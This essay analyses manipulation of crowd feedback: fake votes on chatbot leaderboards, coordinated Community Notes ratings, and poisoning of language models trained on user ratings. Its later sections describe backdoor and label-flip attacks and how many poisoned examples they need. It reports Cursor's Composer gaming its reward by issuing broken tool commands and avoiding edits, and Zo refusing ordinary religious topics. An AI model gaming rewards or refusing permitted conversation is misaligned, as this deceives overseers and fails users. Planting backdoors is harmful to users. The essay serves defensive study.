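All of these attacks were simulations, and the site's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, which would be about 50 out of 1.7 million, could change the top ranks. When the top models are almost tied, confusing first place with second does readers little harm, but developers still get good publicity from ranking first.

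### Making false votes expensive

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack on an undefended leaderboard would cost about $440, nearly all of it to build the detector. They judged each defense by how much it added to that cost. Requiring a login makes the attacker pay for accounts, and limiting votes per account makes the attacker pay for more of them. The site can also refuse to count votes on repeated prompts. They thought the attacker would then have to retrain the detector for each new prompt, at about $2.20 each. At that price, 3,127 votes would cost about $6,900, or $453,000 if all 206,000 prompts had to be new. But Min and colleagues' classifier could tell 25 models apart with almost 80 percent accuracy on prompts it had never seen, so the attacker may not have to retrain the detector at all.

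Another defense is to look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. This catches attackers who vote at random when the target is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking. In one simulation by Min and colleagues, an attacker who voted normally about a fifth of the time cut the detection rate to 20 percent and kept more than 85 percent of the gain. Huang and colleagues suggested publishing slightly inaccurate scores so that anyone who copied them would stand out, but this would have the same drawback for honest users as Reddit's inexact scores.

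Min and colleagues also tried discarding surprising votes. When they ignored every loss by a model that had more than a 70 percent chance of winning, their best attacks still raised a model six or seven places. The filter also distorts honest results. If honest voters prefer one model to another 75 percent of the time, the filter deletes all of the preferred model's losses to the other, so the preferred model appears to win every time.

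The site has adopted several of these measures. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, by May 2025 it checked every chat and vote with a newer version of reCAPTCHA, limited daily votes per internet address, and delayed releasing results so that staff could deal with problems. It also planned to add optional logins. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two stricter filters from that July. One limits how many votes count from the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. The other removes conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which make up less than 4 percent of the total. In September 2025, the site also began to exclude users with statistically anomalous votes, but it didn't report how many attackers or honest users this excluded.

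Other policies may make attacks easier to carry out or harder to notice. In 2025 the company promised to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, but under Arena's April 2026 policy it releases only a fraction of its data. This hinders attackers little, because one of Min and colleagues' two best strategies needed only the public scores, but it leaves outside researchers with less data in which to find an attack. The 2026 policy also lets a model onto the leaderboard after as few as 1,000 votes, and the site may show new models more often, so an attacker who acts soon after a release could encounter the target model more often and have fewer honest votes to outweigh. Developers also use Arena data to improve their models, so false votes could affect training as well as the ranking.

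### How Community Notes scores a note

Arena hides what people are voting for. Community Notes, the system that X uses to add context to misleading posts, instead takes account of who usually agrees with whom. Contributors write notes, often with a link to a source, and others rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

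predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's, f_n. The system learns both numbers from ratings, not from what people say about their politics. When they have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. A program looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values. X shows a note only if its i_n exceeds a threshold, typically 0.40. In the version that *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) describes, f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

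Suppose that raters belong to two camps, with viewpoints of −0.5 and 0.5, that μ is 0.2, and that all raters are equally generous. Ignoring the penalty, the program would fit two notes like this:

| | Helpful ratings from the first camp | Helpful ratings from the second camp | Total | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.30 | −1 |
| Note B | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 0.50 | 0 |

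X would show only note B, although note A has more support. The viewpoint term fully explains why one camp likes note A and the other doesn't, so i_n stays low. Another thousand supporters from the first camp wouldn't raise i_n. Both camps like note B equally, so its support can't come from a shared viewpoint, and the program attributes that support to the note itself.

### Faking agreement and suppressing notes

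This stops a brigade from one camp, but not an attacker who controls accounts in both. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that each rated 100 existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. The system placed the accounts at viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4, so when they all rate the same note helpful, it looks like agreement between opponents. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7 percent would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten helpful ratings from these accounts. Preparing nine such accounts would take 900 ratings, but the attacker could reuse the accounts until X noticed.

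Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise i_n. The model in effect fits a line to a note's ratings across the viewpoint scale, and i_n depends on the line's height at the middle of the scale. If a note's support comes from moderates on one side, a "not helpful" rating from an extreme member of that side tilts the line and raises it in the middle. A filter that checks only for suspicious "helpful" ratings would miss this kind of manipulation.

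These results cover only the core formula. X also looks for groups who rate together and waits for more ratings before settling a note's status. The researchers have since added safeguards against this attack. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, so they have expert knowledge of the system but also an interest in its reputation. X publishes its code and ratings with a 48-hour delay, which made the study possible but also lets an attacker estimate where each account stands.

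Blocking a good note takes less skill than promoting a bad one. If 21 hostile raters join the second camp and reject note B, its support there falls from 70 to 49 percent and its i_n falls to just below 0.40. Those 21 are 17 percent of the note's raters, whereas blocking it under a majority vote would have taken 41. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), a coordinated 5 to 20 percent of raters can suppress helpful notes in simulations. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested this kind of attack by running X's published algorithm on artificial raters, a minority of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. The artificial raters behaved as the algorithm assumes raters do, so the share needed on X could differ.

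Suppression is also hard to detect from outside, because a note that a group has held just below the threshold looks like one that few people cared about. Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, which ran to January 2025, 88 percent still needed more ratings and only 8 percent had helpful status. Low support doesn't prove coordination either, since *Needs More Ratings* reports that contributors disproportionately rate content they disagree with.

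X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with its final decisions, which is effective against people who mark down every good note. But like Dawid–Skene, it is vulnerable to a group that rates honestly except on a few targets, because the group keeps a good record. If the group gets a target rejected, its dishonest ratings of that target also count as correct.

X has tightened its thresholds, and since late 2025 a second model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them. *Needs More Ratings* proposes going further by publishing a note, however few ratings it has, once it has the kind of support that was enough for earlier notes and that support exceeds the opposition by a sufficient margin. Faster publication gives a hostile group less time to organize, but it also leaves fewer honest ratings for someone with nine well-prepared accounts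 to outweigh.

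## Deciding when a chatbot may learn from its users

If X publishes a Community Note too early, the result is one bad note. Updating a chatbot too early can do more harm, because the same model weights produce its answers to every user on every subject. The developer has to decide how long to wait before a conversation can change those weights, and what to check in the meantime. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that most providers of language models train on fixed datasets or paid workers' labels and release a new model every few months. The authors' own company, Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its model within hours.

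### Four possible delays

Suppose a travel site has a chatbot, and a hotel's competitor uses 50 accounts to tell it that the hotel has bedbugs. What the competitor can achieve depends on when conversations change the weights:

| When the weights change | What the competitor gains | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Learns within seconds which wordings work, and can mislead the next traveler | Any check before the change takes effect |
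| Within hours | Several tries a day, against automatic checks only | Time for people to review the data |
| At releases months apart | A few tries a year, but a success can last for months | Quick correction of mistakes |
| Never | Nothing, through conversations | Training data that reflects what users really ask |

If the developer retrains every five hours, the competitor gets about 1,750 tries a year, compared with four if the developer retrains every quarter. Each try may reveal something about the filters. But quarterly retraining lets the competitor spread the bedbug story thinly over three months of conversations, and if the story gets into a release, it stays there until the next one unless somebody notices.

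Users can't change a chatbot's fixed weights as they type, but their messages can still affect a later version. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had policies that let them train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out. Opting out also changes whose messages the model learns from, because hostile users will stay opted in. If 1 percent of users are hostile and half of the others opt out, hostile users make up about 2 percent of those whose messages can be used for training.

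A developer can also delay some kinds of learning more than others. The chatbot platform Pandorabots lets its bots remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything before a bot retains it for everyone. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, the company's chief executive said that trolls from 4chan had tried several times to corrupt its best-known bot, Mitsuku, and failed. This is the company's own claim, but it is plausible, because a supervisor can read a proposed fact and reject it. Nobody can check a change to billions of weights this way, so the developer of a large model has to review the training data and test the result.

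MIT Technology Review (2016) listed similar fixes that people had proposed for Tay, such as keeping newly learned material out of its public posts and preventing it from learning from a single user alone. The second fix would block one troll, but not a competitor with 50 accounts.

### What Microsoft changed after Tay

A Microsoft spokesperson told Quartz that Zo, the company's next English-language chatbot, still learned from its conversations. The spokesperson added that the team also reviewed users' concerns and introduced new capabilities methodically.

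The most visible change was that Zo refused to discuss certain subjects. When Quartz's reporter wrote "I get bullied sometimes," Zo replied sympathetically. When the reporter mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a remark about a bar mitzvah but readily discussed plans to go to church. If a user kept raising a blocked subject, Zo ended the conversation. Certain words triggered these rules regardless of context, so Zo turned away many more teenagers than trolls.

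Blocking topics also failed to stop Microsoft's chatbot Zo from making offensive remarks. In 2017, in only its fourth message to a BuzzFeed News reporter, Zo answered a question about healthcare by calling the Quran "very violent." Microsoft said it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo. It had based the bot's personality on public conversations and some private chats, so the remark may have come from ordinary training data. Blocking a topic doesn't remove anything offensive the model may have learned, which appears whenever the block misses it.

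Microsoft (2018) then published guidelines for chatbot developers. In the announcement, Microsoft credited lessons from Zo and the voice assistant Cortana, but didn't mention Tay. It advised that a pizza-ordering bot should avoid race, gender, religion and politics. Such a bot can easily do this, but a general assistant can't avoid most of what people want to talk about.

Microsoft's training page *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms* adds that developers should filter both users' messages and the bot's replies, and should never leave moderation entirely to bots. It also recommends letting a bot learn from users' reports of abuse once somebody has confirmed them. A group could manipulate this learning loop too, by filing false reports, so its safety depends on who confirms them. Neither document specifies how long a bot should wait before it learns.

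### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022 to study how a bot could improve by talking to the public. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explained in *BlenderBot 3* that they would train the bot in large batches and that "the model is not updated online." Users could give each reply a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down. They also had to promise not to provoke the bot into making offensive statements, according to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

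*'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) reported that the bot became offensive almost as soon as it was available, despite the promise. Its weights were fixed, so trolls could not have taught it to insult other people. The offensive replies had to come from its earlier training, what it found online, or the conversation itself. Meta AI reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of 260,000 messages as inappropriate. That is fewer than 300 messages, but reporters can write a news story from a few screenshots.

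Meta had already studied how to learn from a crowd that includes trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who each labeled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half were helpers, who always gave the right label, and half were trolls, who in the standard version gave the wrong one 80 percent of the time. A classifier learned from 200 of these messages and was then tested on 1,000 new ones.

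The filters split the training messages into parts. For each part, they trained a model on the other parts and compared its predictions with the labels users had given. They could then remove single messages where the two disagreed, remove all messages from users who disagreed too often, or combine both methods. These were the classifier's error rates afterward:

| Filter | No trolls | Standard trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
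|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against standard trolls, the combined filter came close to the best possible result. It found 83 percent of the troll examples, but almost half of the examples it removed were not troll examples. When there were no trolls, the filter raised the error rate from 4 to 5 percent.

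Gaslight trolls post only subtle abuse, without obvious swear words, and label all of it safe. All three filters in the table did worse against them than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggested that this was partly because the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of such abuse. The model meant to catch the trolls learned only from that data. A developer can supply the missing examples by paying people to label some difficult messages.

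Like the discount for correlated votes, a filter that judges users by their record does little against new accounts, such as a group of 50 that each send one message. The study also didn't cover repeated rounds of training, in which one round's mistakes could affect the next round's filter.

### What BlenderBot learned from the public

Real users were less cunning than the simulated ones. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) retrained BlenderBot on its conversations with the public and classed about 30 percent of its users as adversarial. That share depends on a low threshold. They counted a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, so two flagged messages were enough in a conversation of average length (23 messages).

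Many adversarial users were rude to the bot but rated its replies honestly. Paid reviewers approved of 81 percent of the replies that adversarial users had liked, compared with 92 percent of those that other users had liked. Excluding everyone who swore at the bot would therefore have discarded a lot of useful feedback.

Xu and colleagues used the feedback to train a reward model, a program that predicts whether people will consider a reply good. These were its results:

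| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 ratings from users | 80.7% |
| The same ratings, minus those from suspicious users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 ratings from paid reviewers | 88.8% |
| Paid reviewers' ratings plus the filtered user ratings | 89.2% |

Removing suspicious users improved accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, far less than in the simulation, probably because few trolls falsified ratings. A determined group could falsify many more. Paid reviewers' labels were much more useful, but the comparison favors them because paid reviewers also decided the correct answers in the test.

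Users' complaints were particularly unreliable. Of the replies that users flagged as inappropriate, paid reviewers judged 46 percent to be good. A bot that learned from unconfirmed complaints would often learn to avoid good answers.

The choice of text to imitate also mattered. In a smaller version of BlenderBot, the reward model classified 83 percent of replies as good before retraining. Training on everything users had typed cut this to 79 percent. Training on the bot's own replies, each labeled by the reward model, raised it to 90 percent, while adding public conversation datasets instead brought no improvement. This is the best evidence here of what a developer loses by never training on conversations. These scores were partly circular because the reward model also supplied the training labels, but human judges also preferred the final version, BlenderBot 3x. They rated 94.4 percent of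 its replies good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3.

### Retraining within hours at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In September 2025, the company explained how it trained Tab on these reactions. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average score for showing a suggestion is:

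0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Training therefore favors suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance and discourages the rest. The method requires reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, the new Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

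In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In each round, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests and releases the new version only if it finds no significant decline. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

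The loop also rewarded unwanted behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command to one of its tools. Broken commands therefore never earned a bad score, so Composer learned to issue them when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also began to ask more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's monitoring showed that Composer was making fewer edits, and the company changed the reward.

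No attacker was involved in either case. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people who want working code will complain. This is a good argument when the model exploits a flaw in the reward, but it is weaker when users cause the problem deliberately, because they won't complain about getting what they wanted.

Cursor is still much less exposed than Tay was. Programmers see the output privately, so a prankster has no audience. Users also can't dictate what the model will tell others, at least through reactions alone, because accepting a suggestion only reinforces something the model has already produced. And a small group has little influence. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so 1,000 accounts each making 100 requests in two hours would account for about 0.3 percent of its traffic in that period.

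The danger is greater for rare subjects, as it was for rare search phrases. The same 1,000 accounts could outnumber the honest users of an obscure software library and reward suggestions that use it unsafely. General tests of programming ability might not include that library. A successful attack could also do more damage than an offensive tweet, since people run the code. Neither of Cursor's write-ups mentions hostile users, so outsiders can't tell whether Cursor has defenses against them.

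### Why most developers still wait

Tay explains why developers worry about trolls better than it explains why they wait months to train on users' conversations instead of learning live. On a page about machine learning security, Microsoft calls Tay an early example of data poisoning. Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)* quotes the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that Tay greatly influenced its approach to AI. Yet Microsoft's next bot still learned from conversations. Shuster and colleagues cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do to a bot that collects feedback, but they didn't say this was why Meta trained BlenderBot in batches.

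A stronger reason is that developers need to test a stable version. If a model keeps changing, the version that testers approved is not the version that people use. Xu and colleagues found several side effects that a developer would want to catch before release. Training the small BlenderBot to give better replies made it slightly less safe in the most hostile conversations, where its safety score fell from 64 to 60 percent. They then taught it to answer unsafe messages with a stock request to change the subject. This raised the score to 99 percent, but, much like Zo, the bot changed the subject too often, and the reward model rated only 40 percent of its replies as good, down from 90. Varying the stock reply and training the bot not to use it in harmless conversations brought that figure back to 90 percent and kept the bot safe.

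Testing requires separate versions, but Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that they don't have to be months apart. The longer delays make more sense for general chatbots. Developers can check whether a code edit was kept, but somebody has to judge whether advice about an illness or an election has become worse.

Retraining can also damage a model's existing skills. When Meta retrained BlenderBot's safety classifier on public conversations, the classifier's score on those conversations rose from 51 to 98 out of 100, but its score on an older set of deliberately difficult messages fell from 86 to 79. Developers can reduce such losses by mixing old training material with the new, as Shuster and colleagues did when they first trained BlenderBot. Developers can therefore still update a model frequently, but they should test its old skills after every update.

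Protecting privacy adds some delay. Meta let people choose not to share a conversation, and it removed identifying details before using or releasing the rest. A developer has to take these steps before training, since weights can't be corrected afterward the way vote counts can. But if users have given permission and software can remove the personal details, the work may take only hours. Privacy law explains the opt-out settings better than it explains the long gaps between releases.

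Learning from users is hardest for small developers. Cursor needs large batches because individual reactions are noisy, and a company with a few thousand users could not collect billions of tokens in five hours. Large companies have enough conversations, but retraining and testing their biggest models still takes a lot of computing. Even Meta compared its training methods on a 3-billion-weight version of BlenderBot before it retrained the 175-billion-weight version.

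Finally, live learning became less useful. One argument for Tay's design was that it could keep up with the news, but BlenderBot 3 could do this by searching the internet, without changing its weights. Meta AI reported that BlenderBot 3's answers to topical questions were more up to date than those of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, 82 percent of the time. A chatbot can also adapt to individual users by saving notes about them, though this has its own risks.

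Testing and search together seem to best explain why chatbots usually don't learn from their users immediately. Delaying an update gives developers time to test it, and once a chatbot could look up the news, most developers had little to gain from updating it sooner. Developers haven't published enough about their decisions to confirm this explanation.

### A release procedure

The travel site could retrain its chatbot on conversations in seven steps, some of which are checks by people. A developer that updates its chatbot every five hours has no time for those checks, so it has to automate them or limit what each update can change.

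1. Hold. Keep new conversations out of training for a fixed period, such as two weeks, and record which account supplied each one. Check the accounts again at the end, because some will have drawn complaints or bans in the meantime. If a hotel closes during the hold, put the news in a source that the chatbot looks up.

2. Filter. Remove suspicious messages and suspicious users, and limit how much one account can contribute. Pay reviewers to label a sample that includes subtle abuse. If 50 new accounts all mention bedbugs at the same hotel, leave the claim out until somebody has checked it.

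3. Train. Start from an older version that has proved reliable, so that a mistake from the latest round doesn't carry over. Mix in earlier training material to preserve old skills.

4. Compare with the old version. Give both versions the same tests, using questions that users can't influence, and look at each result separately, since a better average can hide a loss of safety. Ask about individual hotels by name, because that is where someone has a reason to cheat. Don't rely on users' approval alone. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source loop like Cursor's, recommends releasing a new model if users accept more of its suggestions than the old one's. A group that distorted the training could distort this comparison too.

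5. Release to a few users. Choose them at random, because the competitor would volunteer. The group also has to be large enough. If offensive replies double from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the developer needs about 23,500 replies from each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level.

6. Watch. Decide beforehand which results will make you withdraw the new version, so that nobody has to argue about it during an incident. Keep asking the questions about individual hotels, since a lie about one of them will hardly affect the overall numbers.

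7. Widen. Move from 1 percent of users to 10 percent and then to everyone, with the old version ready to return at each stage. Don't train on the new version's conversations until it has passed the last stage, or its mistakes may enter the next round before anyone has found them.

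## Training language models on users' ratings

A developer has to decide both how long to hold users' feedback and what a model may learn from it. Preference training adjusts a language model so that it produces more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. Experiments on small models show that users' questions and ratings together can teach a model false claims and unsafe habits. Although a thumbs-up can only approve something the chatbot has already written, users influence what it writes by choosing the questions.

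### From a rating to a changed model

Suppose a traveler asks the travel site's chatbot whether a hotel is clean. Training on the traveler's rating takes four steps:

1. The site logs the question and the chatbot's answer.
2. The traveler presses thumbs up or thumbs down, and the site attaches the rating to the logged answer.
3. The developer turns the ratings into training examples. Some methods use single answers marked good or bad. Others need pairs, in which somebody preferred one of two answers to the same question.
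4. A program adjusts the model's weights, either with the help of a reward model or directly.

A reward model gives each answer a score. Developers usually assume that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability σ(A's score − B's score), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), much as Chatbot Arena does when it ranks models. They train the reward model so that its scores fit the recorded choices. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting point.

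Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. For each pair of answers it calculates a loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

- x is the question, y⁺ is the preferred answer, and y⁻ is the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would give answer y to question x. π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, so each ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer.
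- The difference in brackets is positive if training has favored the preferred answer over the rejected one.
- β controls how far the model moves. With a larger β, a smaller change is enough to reduce the loss, so the model stays closer to the frozen copy.
- σ turns the result into a probability, and −log turns that into a penalty, which is near 0 when the probability is near 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the chance of the preferred answer and halves the chance of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss falls to 0.626. If a hostile rater had swapped the labels, the same change would raise the loss to 0.765, so training would push the model the other way.

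This formula has no term for the rater, so a hundred pairs from one account count as much as a hundred from different people unless the developer corrects for this before training.

### What questions and ratings can teach

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with only questions and ratings. Because the attacker couldn't write the chatbot's answers, they asked questions that already contained a false answer, which the model sometimes repeated, and upvoted it whenever it appeared. GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43 percent of attempts, and two smaller models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it in 47 and 68 percent.

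The researchers then simulated a feedback log of 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest taken from a public set of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr on this log with KTO, which suits thumbs-up data because it learns from single answers marked good or bad. Afterward they asked the model about the same subjects without the manipulative wording. Some questions offered a choice between a true and a false answer, and others were open-ended.

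| What the attacker planted | False or unsafe answer chosen from two | False or unsafe answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51–65% | Mostly absent |
| False financial news | 81% | Mostly absent |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |
| An invented animal, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5 percent of the time and the false news 34 percent of the time. The attack using the animal claim worked best when the attacker's questions also included the plain question an ordinary user might ask, and the model then chose the false claim 65 percent of the time. An attacker who could write false answers directly into the training data got the model to choose them 97 percent of the time and to give them in answer to 93 percent of open questions. The model's score on a test of general knowledge hardly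 changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who looked only at such a test would not have noticed the attack.

The two kinds of test gave very different results. On open questions, which are what people normally ask a chatbot, the model nearly always reverted to its original answers about the animal and the news, even when 40 percent of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. An operator with many honest users is unlikely to face such a high share of poisoned examples.

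The attack was also much weaker with DPO. Hillel and colleagues call its effects comparable to those of KTO, but 11 percent with DPO is far below 51 percent with KTO. The models had only about 7 billion weights, and the experiments used simulated logs instead of real users, with none of the safeguards that a commercial service might have. They show that ratings can change what a model treats as true, but not that a few strangers could do this to a large commercial chatbot.

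The insecure code is the most worrying result because it appeared in answers to open questions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it can already do is easier than teaching it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. If so, a competitor would have trouble getting the travel chatbot to say that a hotel has bedbugs. Getting it to recommend one well-known hotel before another might be easier, since it already mentions both, but nobody tried that in these experiments.

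### Why the number of false ratings may matter more than their share

In another version of the news test, the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false news 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before training. Across their tests, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding ordinary ones did little to reduce it.

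Whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the ratings or a fixed number matters a great deal to a large operator. If the attacker needs 1 percent, a service that trains on 10 million ratings is safe from anyone who can't supply about 100,000. If the attacker needs 100 ratings whatever the total, the service's size gives no protection, and more users make the false ratings harder to find.

The best evidence that attackers need a fixed number of examples comes from a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and inserted documents in which the trigger was followed by gibberish. Every model learned to write gibberish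 after the trigger when its training data included 250 such documents, and none did with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data.

The team found the same pattern when it fine-tuned finished models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

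Hillel and colleagues plausibly suggest that this happens because all the poisoned examples push the model in one direction, while honest feedback about other subjects hardly pushes against it. If so, false ratings should be compared with honest ratings on the same subject, as with rare search phrases. The honest examples in the experiments came from a general collection, so the experiments didn't measure how much protection honest ratings on the same subject would give.

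These findings remain unproven for large production systems. Souly and colleagues let the attacker write the training text, which a person who only rates answers cannot do. They tested simple behaviors and didn't check whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that a model with 13 billion weights is far smaller than the leading models. The evidence for a fixed number in Hillel's news test is even weaker, because the test used at most 10,000 honest examples.

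Some theoretical work suggests the opposite. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzed attackers who add false pairs to a dataset. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, that analysis showed that the number of false pairs an attacker needs grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. The two findings may be compatible, because the theory covers simplified models and an attacker who wants to control the model's overall behavior, whereas the experiments planted one narrow behavior that the rest of the data didn't contradict. A developer can't count on a larger dataset to dilute false pairs that plant a narrow claim, but dilution may still protect a chatbot's general character.

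### Attackers with more access than a user

Much of the recent research concerns people who can flip labels, marking the worse of two answers as the better one. Such people resemble dishonest contractors more than chatbot users. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, started with an existing attack that flipped 5 percent of the labels to make a model write longer answers. They then calculated which flips were redundant and removed them, reducing the number of flips by 8 to 30 percent. On a dataset of 160,800 pairs, this still left more than 5,500 flips, and for one model the attack lost half its effect. The method also requires knowledge of how the reward model represents answers, which a user doesn't have, and the complete labeled dataset, which a user has only if the developer publishes its ratings.

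Yang and colleagues worked out a minimum number of labels that an attacker must flip to manipulate a model trained with a simplified form of DPO. The more strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's target, the more labels the attacker has to flip. In some cases, the researchers can certify that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), by the same researchers, proposes a defense. The developer assumes that at most K labels are false, calculates how much flipping each pair's label would move the model, and removes the K pairs with the largest effect. A milder version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Neither version needs to identify the false labels. The defense limits how far any K flips can move the model, but this limit is weak where the remaining data barely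 constrain the model, which probably includes rare subjects. The defense also discards some of the clearest comparisons, because the pairs with the largest effect are those whose two answers differ most.

A targeted attack can also be hard to detect with general tests. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the preference pairs that most influenced what a reward model learned about safety. Reversing the preference in a few of these pairs substantially lowered the model's safety score but barely changed its score for ordinary chat. An attacker would need the dataset and a similar reward model, and the researchers tested only models with 1 and 3 billion weights.

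Checking one stage of training at a time can also mislead a developer. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They poisoned both the example answers that the model first learns to imitate and the preference data that come afterward. When only the example answers were poisoned, clean preference training almost eliminated the backdoor. Poisoning only the reward model also failed, even with 5 percent of its pairs flipped. But the backdoor worked when the team combined those flips with poison in 2 percent of the earlier examples of refusals. Ratings that look harmless by themselves may therefore revive a backdoor planted earlier. The attacker, or two attackers who happen to share a goal, would need to write training answers as well as rate them.

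### What certified bounds guarantee

A certified bound is a mathematical limit on the damage an attacker can do by any method. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) obtains one by dividing the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and having the models vote on every piece of text. A false record can corrupt only the model trained on its part. Suppose 101 models vote on whether the next word about a hotel should be "clean" or "dirty," and "clean" wins by 70 to 31. An attacker who alters 19 records can change at most 19 votes, which would leave "clean" ahead by 51 to 50, but altering a twentieth record could reverse the result.

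In tests against practical backdoor attacks, this method cut the success rate from between 40 and 48 percent to below 6 percent. It takes a lot of computation, because every model has to run each time the chatbot answers, and each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The guarantees also weaken as an answer gets longer. For models trained on preferences, Ghitu and Wicker certified stretches of eight tokens, or a few words.

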